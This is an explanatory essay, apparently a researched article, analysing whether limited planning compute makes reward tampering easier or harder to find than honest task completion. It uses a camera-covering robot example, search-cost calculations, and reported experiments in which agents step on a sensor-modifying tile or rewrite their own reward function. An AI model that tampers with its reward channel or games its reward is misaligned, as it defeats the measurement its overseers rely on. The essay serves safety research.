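# Does limited planning compute make reward tampering easier or harder to find than doing the task?

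## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent picks an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and uses them to choose later actions that collect as much reward as it can. Suppose such an agent controls a robot arm that sorts machine parts into trays. A camera hangs above the table, and a scoring program calculates from each image the share of visible parts that are in the wrong place. The agent's reward is one minus that share. The engineers want the arm to sort parts, but it can also reach the camera and cover the lens with a rag. The scoring program then finds no misplaced parts, so the reward is 1 at every step, regardless of where the parts are.

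Theorists predict that an idealised agent with unlimited computation would drape the rag over the lens rather than sort the parts. Real agents have limited computation, so they can look only some number of steps ahead and try some number of options before they act. It isn't obvious whether that limit makes the rag easier or harder to find than the sorting. Draping a rag takes far fewer movements than sorting a table of parts, so a short search might find it first. But an agent has to know a fair amount about lenses and scoring programs before it can recognise that a rag could bring reward.

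### Tampering and gaming

The *reward channel* is everything between the state of the world and the number the agent receives. For the robot, that means the lens, the cable, the scoring code and the memory location that stores the score. Even a perfect measure of success needs a channel. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays exactly how good the world is, and points out that someone still has to aim a camera at it, run character recognition on the image and feed the result to the agent. Human raters who supply scores are also part of the channel. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent whose reward comes from a model trained on human feedback might interfere with the feedback, the observations the model works from, the code that implements the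 model, or the machine register that holds the result.

*Reward tampering* means raising reward by interfering with this channel. *Reward gaming* means raising reward through a flaw in how the designers specified it, with the channel left intact. The robot is gaming if it sweeps every part onto the floor, because the camera still sends an accurate picture of an empty table and the engineers' formula gives an empty table full marks. It is tampering if it uses the rag, which earns the same reward by corrupting the picture. *Reward hacking* covers both. An *exploit* is any plan that earns reward without doing the task, and an *honest solution* is a plan that earns reward by doing it.

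Terms vary in the literature, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and explicitly exclude gaming from tampering. Older work on idealised agents mostly uses *wireheading*, after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

One reason to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering is that they need different fixes. Leike and colleagues note that a better reward model can in principle fix gaming. Tampering bypasses or changes the reward model, so preventing it may require more robust software and hardware. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, with better-specified rewards as the fix for one problem and an architecture that prevents the agent from gaining control of its own reward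 signal as the fix for the other.

The division is a little less clean than that in the robot example. If the engineers change the formula to reward only parts that are visibly in the right trays, sweeping the table no longer earns reward. Covering the lens with the rag doesn't either, since a black image shows no parts in trays. But fixing a photograph of well-filled trays in front of the lens still earns full reward. The new formula still rewards tampering but makes it harder to come up with, and that difficulty is the quantity at issue here.

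*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which an agent leaves the evaluator's code alone but produces work that is increasingly hard to judge. If the evaluator is a person, and so part of the channel, this falls somewhere between exploiting a weak test and wearing down the evaluator.

### The ideal agent and the delusion box

The standard model of an agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed so far. It gives shorter programs more weight (a program of length ℓ bits gets weight 2^−ℓ) and drops any program that later observations contradict. It then picks the first action in the best course of behaviour under this weighted mixture. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and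 Hutter (2025) write this choice as a maximum over the next action, then an average over what the agent might perceive, then a maximum over the action after that, and so on to the last time step.

No computer can run AIXI, partly because no general method can determine whether a given program will ever halt, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains. Hutter also defined a cut-down version that limits the programs' length and running time. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) acknowledges that the full version is more a definition of ideal behaviour than an algorithm. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI, which stands outside its world, to a person playing a video game. Nothing that happens in the game can rewrite the player, but the player's score arrives through the screen.

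*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents modelled on AIXI a way to alter their own observations. The task takes place in an inner environment, and a *delusion box* between that environment and the agent can rewrite what the agent observes. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action for the inner environment and a small program for the box to run. The inner environment produces an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the output. The initial program passes everything along unchanged, but the agent can send one that replaces the reward with a 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone. Unlike the robot with its rag, such an agent still sees the world accurately.

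Will it use the box? The agent can't be certain that there is one, so write P(DB) for the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ for the average reward it expects per step without using the box, which is less than 1. Per step, the comparison goes like this:

- Using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1. If the box turns out not to exist, this counts the attempt as worth nothing.
- Not using it is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1. If the box turns out not to exist, this credits ordinary work with the maximum reward.

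The first quantity exceeds the second once P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that averages 0.5 by ordinary work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, and an agent that averages 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91% sure. A competent agent may therefore need more confidence than a poor one, but it doesn't need certainty as long as r̄ is below 1. Both lines are biased towards ordinary work, so these figures are upper limits, and the agent may well switch earlier.

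When Hibbard (2012) restated this argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*, he remarked that it is not a complete proof. Its weakest point is P(DB). Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its surroundings and that its estimate is as high as the argument needs. Hibbard argues that exploration can push the estimate as close to 1 as one likes, but he doesn't show that a given agent would explore in that direction. The argument is otherwise quite general. It doesn't depend on AIXI's particular way of weighting programs, and Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for agents that pursue a fixed goal or try to predict their inputs. Only an agent built to seek knowledge leaves the box mostly alone, because made-up observations teach it nothing.

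Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Their idealised agent has to learn from its rewards what it is meant to bring about. Suppose the robot has only worked with a clear lens. Its history then fits "reward follows sorted parts" and "reward follows what the camera sends" equally well. More history of the same kind will never rule out the second reading, under which the camera is worth interfering with.

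The equations for Ring and Orseau's ideal agent take a maximum over every available action, including every program the box could run. The program that writes a 1 is in that set, so the maximisation evaluates it along with all the others, and the agent doesn't have to search for it. Ring and Orseau note that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and they use such agents to study theoretical limits. They show, roughly, that a reward maximiser will take a tampering plan if it has one to consider, which leaves open how it would find the plan.

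### What a bounded planner is

A *bounded planner* does have to pay. It chooses actions by searching possible futures under a fixed computing budget, and it has three parts.

- The *world model* predicts observations and rewards from actions. The robot's model might predict very accurately where a part lands when the gripper opens, and have nothing useful to offer about the score when something blocks the lens.
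- The *search* proposes sequences of actions, runs them through the world model and compares the rewards that the model predicts. Much depends on the order in which it proposes them.
- The *budget* fixes how many steps ahead the planner simulates (its *horizon*, or depth) and how many alternative plans it tries (its *breadth*). When the budget runs out, the planner acts on the best plan it has found so far.

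In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides (2017) built small planners of this sort that approximate AIXI and run in a web browser. In a typical set-up, the agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Its world model assigns a probability to each hypothesis about where the dispenser is. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more of its samples on the branches that have looked promising. Its budget is 600 sampled futures, each six steps long, so its search cannot reach a dispenser, or an opportunity to tamper, that is seven steps away.

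A bounded planner can miss a tampering plan in different ways. The world model may not represent the fact that makes the plan work. If it does, the plan may still be longer than the horizon. Even if the plan is short enough, the search may sample other plans instead. A planner can miss an honest solution in the same ways, so a smaller compute budget doesn't automatically favour either tampering or doing the task. Leike and colleagues list the planning horizon and the number of search rollouts (sampled futures) among the factors that raise an agent's performance. They expect higher performance to bring more surprising unintended behaviour, but also more skill at staying out of unsafe situations.

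### Two opposing views

On one view, limited computation makes tampering *more* likely, because tampering is often the shorter plan. Sorting a table of parts takes hundreds of accurate movements, while draping a rag takes a handful. Making the task harder lengthens the honest solution but not the tampering plan, since the rag works just as well with ten times as many parts, or with parts that are ten times as fiddly. For any fixed amount of computation, there should be some level of difficulty at which the robot can find the exploit but not the honest solution. The exploit is also reusable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point about an agent that can overwrite the memory location holding its reward, since that one intervention amounts to a perfect performance on every future task.

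The opposing view is that tampering can be harder to find even when it takes fewer steps, because the planner has to recognise that it would raise the reward. There are many short plans, and nearly all of them lower the reward or leave it unchanged. To pick out the plan that uses the rag, the planner's world model has to connect the lens to the image, the image to the scoring program, and the scoring program to the agent's own reward. Designers don't usually supply that knowledge, but they do try to make the honest solution easy to find, for instance with *graded reward* that rises a little as each part is put in place. A weak planner can increase such a reward step by step without knowing where it comes from. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that receives reward 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately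 intelligent agent will try to win, and only a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it could modify its sensors instead.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also supports this side. It says that a simple agent may just associate reward with doing what people ask, and that an agent would need a high level of understanding of computing and machine learning to foresee that an *untried* form of tampering would increase its reward. This need for understanding affects how an agent would come to think of tampering, so it is compatible with the paper's claim about how good a plan overwriting memory is.

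### Finding, preferring and carrying out

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things a planner can do with a tampering plan. The planner *finds* the plan if its search evaluates it. The planner *prefers* the plan if its world model predicts more reward from it than from the alternatives. The planner *carries out* the plan if its actions then succeed in the real world, with the real camera and engineers walking past.

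The delusion box result concerns whether an agent prefers tampering. In that setting, the agent can find the tampering option without any search and carry it out in a single action. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal (a goal pursued as a means to reward) also leaves out finding. Under their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. The first condition concerns carrying out the event and the second gives the agent a reason to prefer it, but neither requires the agent to have noticed the opportunity. They acknowledge this and add that such goals will matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them.

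A planner that easily finds a way to tamper won't necessarily use it, though people who stress short plans tend to assume it will. The planner can simulate using the rag and reject the plan, because its model wrongly predicts a reward of zero for a dark image, or rightly predicts that an engineer will come and take the rag away. It can also prefer to tamper but wait, like the agent in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which behaves well until it can tamper without anyone stopping it.

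An agent may tamper with its reward even if it could not have foreseen doing so. People who stress knowledge tend to make the opposite mistake and infer that such an agent won't tamper. An arm that accidentally knocks the camera sideways and collects a high reward for it has tampered without planning, and a learning agent may well do it again. Everitt and colleagues allow that tampering may not need advanced causal reasoning, since competence often comes before comprehension.

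Two experiments show that what an agent ends up doing can be very different from what its reward favours. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents in a small grid world for fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal, and also for relieving a set of artificial needs. Some agents had an action that reset the needs directly, which is tampering. Tampering alone could never earn more than 0.75 in an episode, and on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that completed the task earned more than that. The behaviour that earned the most reward was to tamper once or twice and also do the task. Yet agents with the tampering action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. These were *model-free learners*, which adjust their behaviour from past rewards without simulating futures, so the result doesn't carry over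 directly to planners.

In the other experiment, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and some then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below one percent and notes that the training conditions were artificial. We can't tell from the rate alone whether tampering is hard to find, because the reward function stays the same whether a model never thought of editing it, thought of it and declined, or tried and failed.

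## What it costs to find a plan

In a small version of the sorting job, the arm chooses from four commands at each step, so its *branching factor*, written b, is 4. One sequence of five commands drapes the rag over the lens. One sequence of twelve puts six stray parts into their trays, using two commands per part. For now, the scoring program gives a reward of 1 if it finds no misplaced part in the image and 0 otherwise, so both plans get the same reward and a half-finished plan gets none. This example also assumes that the planner's world model predicts all of this correctly. That assumption is generous, but it isolates the compute needed for the search.

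### Searching in order of length

The simplest search evaluates every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. With b actions available at each step, there are b^d plans of d steps. Here b is 4, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 plans of five steps, the length of the tampering plan, and 4^12 = 16,777,216 plans of twelve steps, the length of the honest plan. Including shorter plans adds about a third to each figure. The planner finds the tampering plan after at most 1,364 evaluations, but reaches the honest plan only after evaluating all 5,592,404 plans of eleven steps or fewer. With any budget between those two numbers, it finds the tampering plan and misses the honest one.

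This search takes a lot of memory because the planner has to store every plan of one length to build the plans that are one step longer. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, analysed a method that avoids this. *Iterative deepening* follows one plan at a time to a limit of one step, discards its work, starts again with a limit of two, and continues until it succeeds. It repeats a lot of work, but most plans are at the deepest level, so the total is at most (1 − 1/b)^−2 times b^d. With four commands, that factor is about 1.8. Like the simpler search, iterative deepening always finds the shortest rewarded plan first.

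Korf also proved that a search given only a starting point, a set of actions and a test for success cannot improve on b^d by more than a constant factor. If it skipped some plans of length d, it might miss the only one that succeeds.

The view that limited computation favours tampering is based on this arithmetic. The honest plan has seven more steps, so finding it takes 16,384 times as many evaluations. If two more stray parts turn up, the honest plan grows to sixteen steps and takes 4.3 billion evaluations to find, while the plan with the rag still takes 1,024.

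The formula overstates how much search is needed when different sequences lead to the same situation. Moving a bolt and then a nut leaves the table the same as moving the nut first, so a planner that detects this can drop one of the two sequences. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, give an extreme case with two actions, one of which always leads back to the starting state. Dropping duplicates there leaves 2d plans to check instead of 2^d. Such reductions compound with plan length, so they tend to help more in finding the longer plan.

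### Reward for partial progress

If the robot instead gets a graded reward that picks out the right command at every step, the planner can try four commands, keep the best, and move on. Twelve steps then take 12 × 4 = 48 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for the tampering plan with the rag. If the score rises only when a part lands in its tray, the planner has to search two steps at a time, which takes 6 × 4^2 = 96 evaluations. In both cases the honest plan takes far fewer evaluations to find than the tampering plan, even though it is more than twice as long.

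Most rewards fall somewhere between these extremes. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a way to measure where. Its procedure tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one with m random continuations, and averages the rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats. The *effective horizon* is H = k + log_b m, where b is the number of actions available at each step and k and m are the smallest values that still find the best plan. The compute needed grows as b^H instead of b^T, where T is the full length of the task. H is about as large as T if only one complete sequence gets any reward, but it hardly depends on T if every right action is rewarded.

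Laidlaw and colleagues show that H stays small even if all the partial rewards come at the end, because random continuations of a good first action still score better on average than random continuations of a bad one. The engineers could photograph the table once, after the last step, and a planner could still work out the first step with little compute, as long as the score counts parts.

They also calculated H for 155 deterministic video games and grid worlds. In about two-thirds of them, trying each possible next action and then continuing at random was enough to identify the best action, given enough continuations. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps of experience, yet two standard learning algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. H was weaker at predicting how much extra graded reward would help. Across 77 modified grid worlds,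 its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for one algorithm and 0.35 for the other.

In an older example, Korf used the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a tray. His program estimated progress by adding up how far each tile was from its proper place. It solved all 100 random puzzles he tried, with solutions averaging 53 moves. The median time was half an hour at about 1.5 million positions a minute, or around 45 million positions. Even with only two choices per move, there would be 9 million billion sequences of 53 moves.

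Whether the planner finds the sorting plan first depends on how often the reward registers progress. If it registers progress once, halfway through, the planner solves two six-step problems, for a total search of 2 × 4^6 = 8,192, and still finds the rag first. If it registers progress every four steps, the planner solves three four-step problems, for a total search of 3 × 4^4 = 768, and finds the sorting plan first. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the general rule for a search that can restart from promising points. With q such points (counting the start), a search that would have taken time T takes, at best, about q times the q-th root of T.

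The spacing of restart points matters as much as their number. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) gives a later bound that depends on the most difficult stretch between restart points. If the robot's score rose after the first and second commands and then not again until the end, finding the remaining ten steps would still take over a million evaluations.

All of this assumes that the signs of progress are reliable. The 2024 paper on restarts also gives the example of a tree of two-way choices 100 steps deep, with 1,000 markers at the halfway level, only one of which is on the way to the solution. Searching below every marker in turn takes about 1001 × 2^51 steps. That is far fewer than the 2^100 needed for exhaustive search, but nearly all of them are below the 999 false markers. A greedy search that spends most of its time below the first rewarding point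 it meets can do even worse than exhaustive search. A sorting job may well have false markers too, for example if a part placed in its tray early blocks the way to the next tray.

### Many ways to do the task

So far the sorting job has had exactly one solution. Real tasks usually have many, since the arm can take the parts in different orders and by different routes. Suppose 100,000 of the 16.8 million twelve-step sequences clear the table, and the reward again comes only when the job is finished.

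Searching in order of length gains little from this, because the planner still has to try every plan of eleven steps or fewer first. Random sampling gains much more, because the expected number of tries is one divided by the total probability of success. A planner that draws twelve-step sequences at random needs about 168 tries on average to hit a solution, while one that draws five-step sequences needs 1,024 to hit the solution that uses the rag. The honest solution also takes fewer simulated steps, about 2,000 compared with 5,120. Orseau and colleagues give an extreme example of the same contrast: if half of all sequences of length d succeed, sampling takes roughly d log d steps, and enumeration takes at least 2^d.

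That comparison slightly overstates how easy the honest solution is to find, because short plans also come in many versions. A planner drawing twelve-step sequences will sometimes get one that starts with the five rag commands and then does something irrelevant. There are 4^7 = 16,384 such sequences, assuming that nothing in the last seven steps pulls the rag off again. If there are also 100,000 honest sequences, the planner finds an honest one first about 86% of the time. But if the five rag commands work from any position of the arm, they can start at any of eight points in the sequence. That gives about 131,000 tampering sequences, so the planner is slightly more likely to find tampering first. A long task therefore needs a great many solutions to make up for its length. In the simplest case, where the rag commands must come first, the break-even number is b raised to the difference in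 length.

Planners also seldom treat all actions as equally likely. Orseau and colleagues analyse a search with a guide that assigns a probability to every action. The search tries plans in increasing order of their length divided by their probability under the guide, and it reaches each plan within that number of evaluations. Suppose the guide gives each correct sorting command a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other three commands. The search then takes at most 12/0.9^12, or about 42, evaluations to reach the sorting plan. If every command in the rag plan is one of the unlikely three, the limit for that plan is about 120 million.

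With a neural network as the guide, the method solved all 1,000 test levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. It examined about 6,600 positions per level, and its solutions averaged 40 moves. With no guide and a cap of 100,000 positions per level, the same search solved 88 levels. But the network had first trained for 3.5 billion steps, on a reward that included a point for each box in place. Guidance of this sort moves much of the computation needed to find honest plans from the search into the training, and it can do the same for exploits if training has rewarded them.

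### Is tampering all or nothing?

Partial credit may make honest plans easier to find, but tampering may not earn any. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post, starts from the intuition that exploits are "sharp", meaning that they earn far more reward than plans that differ from them only slightly. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models.) A comment in the discussion applies this to wireheading. In its example, seizing the reward button takes five actions, WWWWW. An agent that does WWWWX has done 80% of the wireheading but will probably get little reward, because it has neither the button nor any progress on the task. A plan to seize the button can therefore be hard to find even if it is simple to describe.

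Of the robot's 1,024 five-step sequences, 15 differ from the rag plan in a single command, and none of them gives the planner any sign that it is close. This sharpness doesn't make the rag plan harder to find by exhaustive search, but it prevents the planner from using partial rewards to shorten the search, as it can for sorting. The argument therefore matters a great deal for a planner that follows partial rewards, but is irrelevant to one that works through plans in order of length.

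But some tampering earns partial credit. Suppose the score drops a little for every misplaced part in the image. The first three commands, which fetch, grip and lift the rag, earn nothing, but each of the last two slides it further across the lens and hides more parts. The planner has to search for the first three commands together, without feedback from the score, but can then choose the last two one at a time. This takes 4^3 + 2 × 4 = 72 evaluations instead of 1,024. Influencing a human rater may also be gradual, if a slightly flattering report gets a slightly better score. Overwriting a memory location is much closer to all or nothing, since writing to a neighboring address usually achieves nothing or crashes the program.

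The design of the reward channel also affects how much search tampering takes. Suppose the robot has three cameras, each of which takes five commands to cover. If the scoring program averages three pass-or-fail scores, every covered lens raises the reward, so the planner can find the plan in three stages, using 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 evaluations. If the program takes the lowest of the three scores, the reward doesn't rise until all three lenses are covered, so the planner needs a single fifteen-step search of about 1.07 billion evaluations. Another commenter on the forum post had a related idea, that "elaborate ruses are unstable": if someone has tampered with many sensors in just the right way, a small disturbance may expose it.

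Honest tasks can be sharp too. One commenter describes landing a plane on an aircraft carrier, where a good landing earns 100 points, a crash loses 1,000, and ejecting safely over the sea earns 0. Landing is sharp for a pilot who takes ten seconds to react, because any late mistake is fatal, but not for one who reacts in a tenth of a second and has time to recover. Similarly, a planner that can correct its mistakes as it goes doesn't need to find one exact sequence of actions to carry out an exploit.

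The experimental evidence concerns sharpness with respect to a model's weights rather than its actions. In the forum post's experiment, small language models earned reward for positive sentences and a bonus for the word "Nietzsche". The author then slightly changed the trained models' weights and found that reward fell much more steeply in models that had learned to exploit the bonus, especially when only the last layer was changed. But in that version of the experiment, every extra "Nietzsche" earned another point, so the models could increase their reward one word at a time, and they found the exploit easily.

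Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the idea better support. They derive a link between how flat the reward is around a trained model's weights and how accurate the reward model is there. They also show that steering training towards flatter regions reduces reward hacking, including cases where a model learns to fool another language model that grades its maths. This is good evidence that exploits and sharp regions occur together in training. It is little evidence about whether a planner gets partial credit on the way to a tampering plan, and it concerns mistakes in rewards, whereas the rag plan involves a corrupted channel.

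### Three meanings of "short"

People who call tampering the shorter plan usually mean that it takes fewer actions. They could also mean that it has a shorter description, or that it takes less computation to work out. A plan can be short by one of these measures and very long by another. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the quickest solution takes over a billion moves, and only the finished stack earns any reward, so a search over moves has no chance of finding a solution. But Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, searched over programs that generate moves, and found one with ten instructions that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Running it on 30 disks took 33 billion steps of computation.

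The basis of that method is *Levin search*, after the mathematician Leonid Levin, which takes both description and computation into account. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains it as running all possible programs side by side, where a program of length ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^−ℓ of the computing time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that runs on an ordinary computer:

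1. Set a time limit t.
2. Run each program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, for at most t × 2^−ℓ steps.
3. If one of them produces a correct solution, stop. Otherwise double t and start again.

A program with an ℓ-bit description that needs s steps finishes once t reaches about 2^ℓ × s. The earlier rounds together take about as much compute again, so the total is on the order of 2^ℓ × s. Adding one bit to the description therefore increases the total as much as doubling the running time.

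The robot has four commands, so picking one takes 2 bits, and the five rag commands take 10 bits if there is no pattern in them. The twelve sorting commands would take 24 bits written out in full. But if they are the same two commands repeated six times, and "repeat six times" takes 4 bits, the sorting plan takes only 8 bits. If each command takes one step of computation to simulate, sorting now comes first. If simulating the gripper's contact with a part makes each sorting command take ten times as many steps, the rag comes first again.

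| Plan | Actions | Description | Computation | 2^ℓ × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drape the rag | 5 | 10 bits | 5 steps | 5,120 |
| Sort, with cheap simulation | 12 | 8 bits | 12 steps | 3,072 |
| Sort, with costly simulation | 12 | 8 bits | 120 steps | 30,720 |

A tampering plan can also be easy to describe but hard to compute. For example, the plan might be "try every password until one opens the scoring program." The break-in itself may take only a few actions, but working out the password could take an enormous amount of computation.

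The compute needed to find a plan includes the compute needed to test it. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that Levin search is effective only when results can be checked quickly. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the method to tasks that involve chance, and counts all the repeated runs needed to confirm that a plan works. A plan that usually fails because of a small mistake needs more of those runs.

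Description length also depends on the language the planner uses to describe plans. In theory, switching languages changes it only by a constant, but these plans are so short that the constant determines which one is shorter. Suppose the arm gets a fifth command that clears two stray parts at once. The honest plan shrinks from twelve steps to three, and an exhaustive search for it takes 5^3 = 125 evaluations. The rag plan still takes five steps, and with five commands to choose from at each step, the search for it grows to 5^5 = 3,125 evaluations.

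Experience can supply such shortcuts. Schmidhuber's program failed to get beyond three disks in a week when it started from scratch. It succeeded within days after it had learned to write a row of ones followed by an equal row of twos. Reusing pieces of that solution made the search about a thousand times faster. A robot that has sorted parts for years should have many pieces to reuse for sorting and few for draping rags over lenses.

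### When the shorter plan comes first

It isn't a given that the exploit is shorter in the first place. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that older exploits were mostly simple or took a long time to learn, and that recent ones often involve several steps. Where the exploit does take fewer actions, and the world model correctly predicts its reward, whether it comes first depends on how the planner searches:

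- A planner that works through plans strictly in order of length will always find it first.
- A planner that follows partial rewards will tend to find it first if the longest unrewarded stretch of the exploit is shorter than the longest unrewarded stretch of the honest plan. Total length matters much less.
- A planner that samples at random will tend to find it first unless the honest solutions outnumber the versions of the exploit.
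- A planner with a guide or a stock of ready-made routines will find it first only if they don't favour the task too strongly.
- A planner that searches over programs will find it first if its description is short enough, and its simulation cheap enough, to give it the lower combined cost.

A planner will probably find a five-step exploit before it finds the solution if the task is new to it, has only one right answer, and gives no reward until the whole answer is complete. A robot that has already sorted thousands of tables and gets a little reward for each part probably won't find the exploit first.

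## How far ahead the planner looks

So far, the robot could search as deeply as a plan required if it had enough compute. Most planners save compute by fixing a horizon in advance, and they ignore any reward that arrives after it. This can make them miss either the tampering plan or the honest one, depending on how soon each yields reward and how much.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. An exact calculation would follow every action, and every observation and reward that might result, for all m steps of the horizon. MC-AIXI samples some of those futures instead and stores them in a tree. Each sample goes like this:

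1. Start at the present moment and move down the tree. A selection rule picks each action, and the world model generates an observation and a reward in response.
2. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. From there, pick actions at random until the simulated future is m steps long.
4. Go back up the path and update the average reward recorded at each point.

When its time runs out, the planner takes the first action with the highest average. It sees what actually happens, then plans again from the new situation.

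The selection rule gives each action a score of V + C√(ln T / n). V is the action's average reward so far, scaled between 0 and 1. T is the number of times the search has visited this point, n is the number of times it has tried this action there, and C is a constant the designer chooses. The search tries untried actions first.

Suppose the search has visited a point 100 times. It has tried one command 60 times, with a scaled average of 0.5, and another only 5 times, with an average of 0.3. If C is 1, their scores are 0.78 and 1.26, so the search tries the second command next. If C is 0.1, the scores are 0.53 and 0.40, so it tries the first again. Lowering C therefore makes the search tree deeper and narrower.

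Veness and colleagues note that, with a suitable C, the averages converge to the values that an exact m-step calculation would give. More samples therefore improve the planner's estimates for the next m steps but don't extend its search beyond them.

### A tampering tile in a maze

The planners in AIXIjs use this search with a fixed number of samples per move. For one demonstration, Aslanides added a tile to the maze that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent has stepped on it, it perceives every reward as about 10^16, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely.

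The agent begins by looking for the reward dispenser as usual, and this exploration eventually brings the tile within its six-step planning horizon. It then heads straight for the tile instead. After that, every action earns the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again. It would have preferred the tile from the start if it had been able to plan that far ahead.

Aslanides varied the default settings (600 samples, m = 6 and C = 1) one at a time in environments without the tampering tile, using an agent that already knew the true environment. With very few samples, the agent never found the dispenser. About 400 samples seemed a realistic minimum, and performance approached the best possible as the number of samples rose. An agent needs more samples if it doesn't know where the dispenser is.

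The length of the horizon mattered surprisingly little in the maze. One reason is that a longer horizon is of little use without exponentially more samples. Another is that two steps were often enough for an agent that didn't know where the dispenser was. Such an agent thinks any unvisited tile might be the dispenser, so it nearly always has some expected reward to move toward a step or two away. A tampering tile at a known location doesn't add expected reward to the tiles leading to it, so a two-step planner would notice it only within two steps.

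Horizon mattered much more in a second environment, a chain with two actions. One action gives an immediate reward of 4 and sends the agent back to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has taken it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Agents with m of at least 6 found the large reward, which averages about 167 per step. Agents with a shorter horizon received less. The chain involves no tampering, but the delayed reward could just as well come from an exploit.

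Even with a long enough horizon, the search found the 1,000 reliably only when C was between 0.05 and 0.5. With C at 0.01, it settled on the immediate 4 before properly trying anything else. With C at 1, 5 or 10, it found the 1,000 only some of the time. A random sequence of six actions has a 1 in 64 chance of being the right one, so the search needs to try alternatives but also follow up on the good ones.

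The maze demonstration makes tampering easy in two ways. First, the agent's model must already predict the tile's effect, because the agent heads for the tile from several steps away without ever having stepped on it. Without that prediction, the agent would have no reason to go there, however far ahead it planned. Second, the reward is so large that a single sampled future that reaches the tile outweighs all the others. Most reward channels have a maximum, so a planner can find a tampering plan and still not choose it.

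### Seeing tampering and preferring it

Suppose that tampering takes k steps and then yields a reward of 1 per step, while the task takes g steps to set up and then yields 0.6 per step. Within a horizon of m steps, tampering yields m − k and the task yields 0.6 × (m − g), but either plan yields nothing if the horizon is too short to reach its first reward. The table compares a case where tampering is quicker (k = 3, g = 8) with one where the task is quicker (k = 8, g = 3).

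| Horizon m | Quick tampering, k = 3 | Slow task, g = 8 | Slow tampering, k = 8 | Quick task, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 12 | 4.2 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 13 | 4.8 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 27 | 13.2 | 22 | 16.2 |

When tampering is quicker than the task, the planner chooses tampering at every horizon above 3. At horizons between 4 and 8, the task's reward is too far ahead for the planner to find. Shortening the horizon can't make this planner do the task, because a horizon too short to reach the reward from tampering is also too short to reach the task's reward.

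When the task is quicker than tampering, the planner does the task over a wide range of horizons. At horizons of 4 to 8 steps, it finds reward only from the task. From 9 steps it also finds reward from tampering, but it doesn't choose tampering until the horizon reaches 16, because tampering starts yielding reward later and needs enough steps at its higher rate to catch up.

If the task pays r per step, slow tampering earns more than the task once the horizon m exceeds k + r(k − g)/(1 − r). For k = 8, g = 3 and r = 0.6, this threshold is 15.5. If the robot gets better at its job and earns 0.9 per step, the threshold rises to 53, so the robot needs a horizon of at least 54 before it prefers to tamper.

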